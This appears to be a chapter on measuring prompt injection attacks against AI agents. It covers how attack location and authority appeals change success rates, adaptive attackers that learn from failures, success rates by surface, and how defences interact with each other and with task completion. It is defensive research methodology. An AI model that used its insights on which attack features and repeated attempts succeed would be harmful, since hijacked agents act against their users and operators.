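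Each possible source of data on real injections misses different ones. Incident reports mostly cover attacks that succeeded and did visible damage. Researchers can search public web pages for planted instructions, but not private emails or the output of a company's internal tools.

Companies that run agents have better data. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, many Anthropic products use prompt injection probes, which inspect tool results and flag content that looks like a planted instruction. Counting the flags by location would give a rough mixture of attack locations, but only for attacks that the probes recognise. Suppose 90% of real attacks use page text and the rest use tool descriptions, and a detector catches 80% of the first group but only 20% of the second. Page text would then account for 97% of the flagged attacks, and the estimated average effect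 of authority would be about 0.5 points instead of 2.

Competitions supply thousands of attacks with known outcomes. The security company Gray Swan built a benchmark from its public competitions by removing duplicates and keeping 1,804 attacks that worked on several of the target models. These attacks are useful for testing a model against strong attacks, but they are a poor guide to how often real attackers use each kind of attack, because the organisers chose the scenarios, the participants were trying to win, and the selection favoured attacks that transfer well between models.

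With data this incomplete, a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single population AMCE. If the team believes that between 5% and 30% of attacks use tool descriptions, authority's average effect is between 1 and 6 points. For any mixture of settings, the average lies between the smallest and largest effects in the separate settings. A team that finds a positive effect in every setting it tested therefore knows that the average over those settings is positive, even without data on attackers.

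### Attackers who choose what works

A more serious objection to average effects is that attackers adapt. They try several approaches and keep the one that succeeds, so the average over all approaches understates the risk from a determined attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against prompt injection.

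Anthropic's tests show how much results can depend on the attacker. The tests use Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its failures. On 40 coding scenarios, an early version succeeded in 2.7% of attempts against Claude Opus 5. A version that Gray Swan had trained for longer, on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.9% on the same scenarios. Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the early version (2.7% vs. 9.3%) but much less safe against the later one (90.9% vs. 56.9%).

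Repeated attempts also help an attacker. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 on computer use, where an agent operates a graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, but within 200 attempts the attacker had broken 78.6% of the scenarios, which fits 11 out of 14. If every attempt had had the same independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would almost certainly have broken all 14 within 50 attempts, so the scenarios must have differed greatly in difficulty.

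These tests may overstate the risk from ordinary attackers. Anthropic points out that Shade trains on the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each, while a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection with each attempt. But the tests may understate the risk from the best attackers, because Gray Swan trained the coding attacker on earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged on the new ones.

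Average effects and worst-case tests serve different purposes. A company that wants assurance that its agent is safe should test it with the strongest adaptive attacker it can find, and average effects can't replace that test. But to diagnose vulnerabilities and choose where to put a defence, the company needs effects that it can attribute to particular features, which a single successful attack can't provide.

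An invented example shows why it needs both. Plain requests succeed 10% of the time on web pages and in tool descriptions. Texts that invoke authority succeed 10% of the time on web pages and 30% in tool descriptions. If 90% of attacks use web pages, and half of the attacks in each location invoke authority, the overall success rate is 11%. The company then blocks all planted text in tool descriptions, and the attackers who used them switch to web pages, where they succeed 10% of the time. The overall rate falls by only one point, but the success rate of the best available attack falls from 30% to 10%. The company learned what to block from the factorial experiment, and the change in the worst case shows how much the block helps against an attacker who would have found the weakness.

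A team can combine the approaches by running an adaptive attacker inside a factorial design. The team assigns each of the attacker's searches a location and a user task, gives every search the same number of attempts, and records whether any attempt succeeded. The experiment then measures how location affects what a persistent attacker can achieve. This takes a lot of computation, because a search with 200 attempts counts as a single observation.

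### Whether old results apply to new models

Most published estimates of feature effects, including TRAP's, come from models that their developers have since replaced. Even the September figures for Fable 5.1 were out of date within ten weeks, when Anthropic announced its successor in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Results from a developer's older models can reverse in a newer one. In the study by Sakib and colleagues, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable to text in a tool's output, but the newer GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to text in the tool's description. A company that decided which location to guard by testing the three older models would have chosen the wrong one for GPT-5.4.

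Transfer between tasks on the same model looks more promising. Sakib and colleagues predicted a model's riskier location in a new environment with 76.9% accuracy (95% interval 60% to 92%). The resulting gain in detected attacks averaged 6.6 points, but its interval, −1.5 to 18.2, includes zero. They found no comparable transfer to new model families.

It is safest to treat an old estimate as a hypothesis and test it in a small new experiment. The team keeps a balanced subset of its original attacks and reruns it whenever the model changes. If the old model is still available, the team should rerun the subset on that model too, since the agent's software may also have changed.

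Attack features can't be compared reliably when the new model resists nearly every attack. In Gray Swan's benchmark, only 5 of 7,124 runs on Fable 5.1 ended in a successful attack, which is too few to show whether authority or urgency works better. Detecting a doubling of the success rate from 0.1% to 0.2% would take about 23,500 independent runs per level. Stronger attacks make the comparison feasible by raising the baseline success rate, but the results then apply to those attacks and may not hold for weaker ones, since features that help a weak attack may add nothing to a strong one.

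### Injection rates by surface in late 2026

Developers now publish success rates for several surfaces, meaning the kinds of environment in which an agent works. Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.1, from September 1, 2026, are among the most detailed:

| Surface | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no injection safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, without and with safeguards |
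|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, early attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 and 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 and 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 and 2 of 14 |
| Web browser | 10 | 2.64% | 0% | 10 and 0 of 110 |

The table can't show that coding agents are the most vulnerable, because each surface has its own scenarios and attacks. The browser attacks were also developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Gray Swan's benchmark puts the surfaces in the opposite order. After 15 attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 had succeeded in 4.1% of cases for computer use, 0.3% for coding and none for other tool use. Measuring the effect of surface would require the same attack goals and comparable texts on each one, as in the study of tool outputs and descriptions.

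Comparisons over time have a similar problem. The Decoder reported a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark in July 2026. In September, Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model. By then, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report and changed how it treated requests that trigger a safety classifier, so the higher rate isn't evidence that Opus 5 became less safe.

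Comparisons between models on the same attacks are more informative. On the September benchmark, the success rate after 15 attempts was 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for the strongest model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic left out models that had been targets in the competitions, because participants had tailored attacks to them. The size of the gap suggests a real difference in resistance to these attacks, though an attacker who trained against Fable 5.1 might do much better. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test it included.

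The results also isolate the effect of the safeguards fairly well, because both columns for a surface use the same scenarios. But in the browser test, the safeguards combine the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so the fall from 2.64% to zero can't be attributed to either layer alone.

### Testing a defence as one more attribute

To measure a defence, a team can treat it as another attribute with the levels "off" and "on", and assign it at random, independently of the attack's features. It is better to run every attack both with and without the defence, keeping the user task and the order of tools the same. The interaction between the defence and an attack feature is again a difference of differences. Suppose plain requests succeed 20% of the time without the defence and 10% with it, while authority texts succeed 40% and 12% of the time. The defence lowers these rates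 by 10 and 28 points, so the interaction is −18 points, and authority's advantage shrinks from 20 points to 2. If the interaction were zero, the defence would lower both rates equally and authority would keep its 20-point advantage. The team should also estimate the defence's interaction with location, since a defence may work in some places and not others. Repeating the user's request, for example, helped against text in tool outputs but not in tool descriptions.

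The effect of a defence can also depend on the model. For four models that have since been replaced, Anthropic published attack success rates in a web browser with no safeguards, old safeguards and improved safeguards. The improved safeguards lowered the rate by 11.9 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (from 13.8% to 1.9%) and by 6.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5 (from 8.0% to 1.4%). The relative reduction was between 80% and 86% for all four models, so the difference in points mostly reflects the models' different starting rates.

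That regularity did not hold in the later coding tests. Here are the results for the stronger Shade attacker, with the models' extended reasoning switched on. The last two columns are calculations:

| Model | Without probes | With probes | Reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 72.7 points | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 52.8 points | 61% |
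| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 44.1 points | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 3.7 points | 19% |

Sonnet 5 was by far the most robust model without probes but gained little from them, and Fable 5.1 had the lowest attack success rate with probes. Perhaps the few attacks that succeed against Sonnet 5 are also the ones the probes miss. Whatever the reason, a company can't estimate its protection by subtracting the probes' average effect from a model's unprotected rate.

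Defences can also interact with one another. When a classifier detects content related to cyberattacks, Anthropic's software passes the request from Fable 5.1 to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In this test, about 64% of requests went to the older model, and nearly nine in ten of those ended in a compromise. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself did. Anthropic attributes the gap between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 almost entirely to this fallback, which suggests that a safeguard against misuse made the agent easier to hijack. However, the classifier selected requests by their content, so the ones it passed on may have contained stronger attacks. Researchers could measure both effects and their interaction by switching off the classifier in a random half of the runs and switching off the probes in a random half of each resulting group.

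A defence also needs testing against attackers who know about it. The team can add an attribute for whether each attack was developed against the unprotected agent or against the agent with the defence on. If the defence lowers the success rate by 30 percentage points for attacks developed against the unprotected agent but only 5 for attacks developed against the defended one, most of its benefit will disappear once attackers adapt.

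### Measuring the cost to useful work

Each experiment should include runs without any attack, with the defence again assigned at random, because a defence that stops every attack by stopping the agent from doing its job is worthless. These runs are important even in a security study, since nearly all of an agent's real work is free of attacks.

Attack success rates alone are not enough to decide whether a defence is worth using. Suppose one run in 10,000 contains an attack, and a defence lowers the attack success rate from 10% to 2% but makes the agent fail 1% of the harmless tasks it would otherwise have completed. In a million runs there are 100 attacks, so the defence prevents 8 compromises and causes up to 10,000 harmless tasks to fail. That could be worthwhile for an agent that controls bank accounts but not for one that recommends novels.

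Small losses in task completion are hard to measure. In the defence tests by Sakib and colleagues, the agents completed more user tasks when the software repeated the user's request. But the published percentages fit 31 and 35 of 48 runs, and a difference of four could easily be chance. A comparison of that size can reliably detect only a loss of about 27 percentage points. That was enough to show that the tool filter greatly reduced task completion, but a defence that caused one task in ten to fail would probably have looked harmless.

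To show that a defence lowers the task completion rate by less than 2 percentage points, a team needs a one-sided equivalence test. If the agent normally completes 80% of its tasks and the defence has no effect on that rate, 80% power requires about 4,900 independent harmless runs with the defence and as many without. Running the same tasks in both conditions reduces this number. The team should also record time, expense and how often the agent interrupts the user for approval, since a defence can leave the completion rate unchanged but make the agent too slow or annoying to use.
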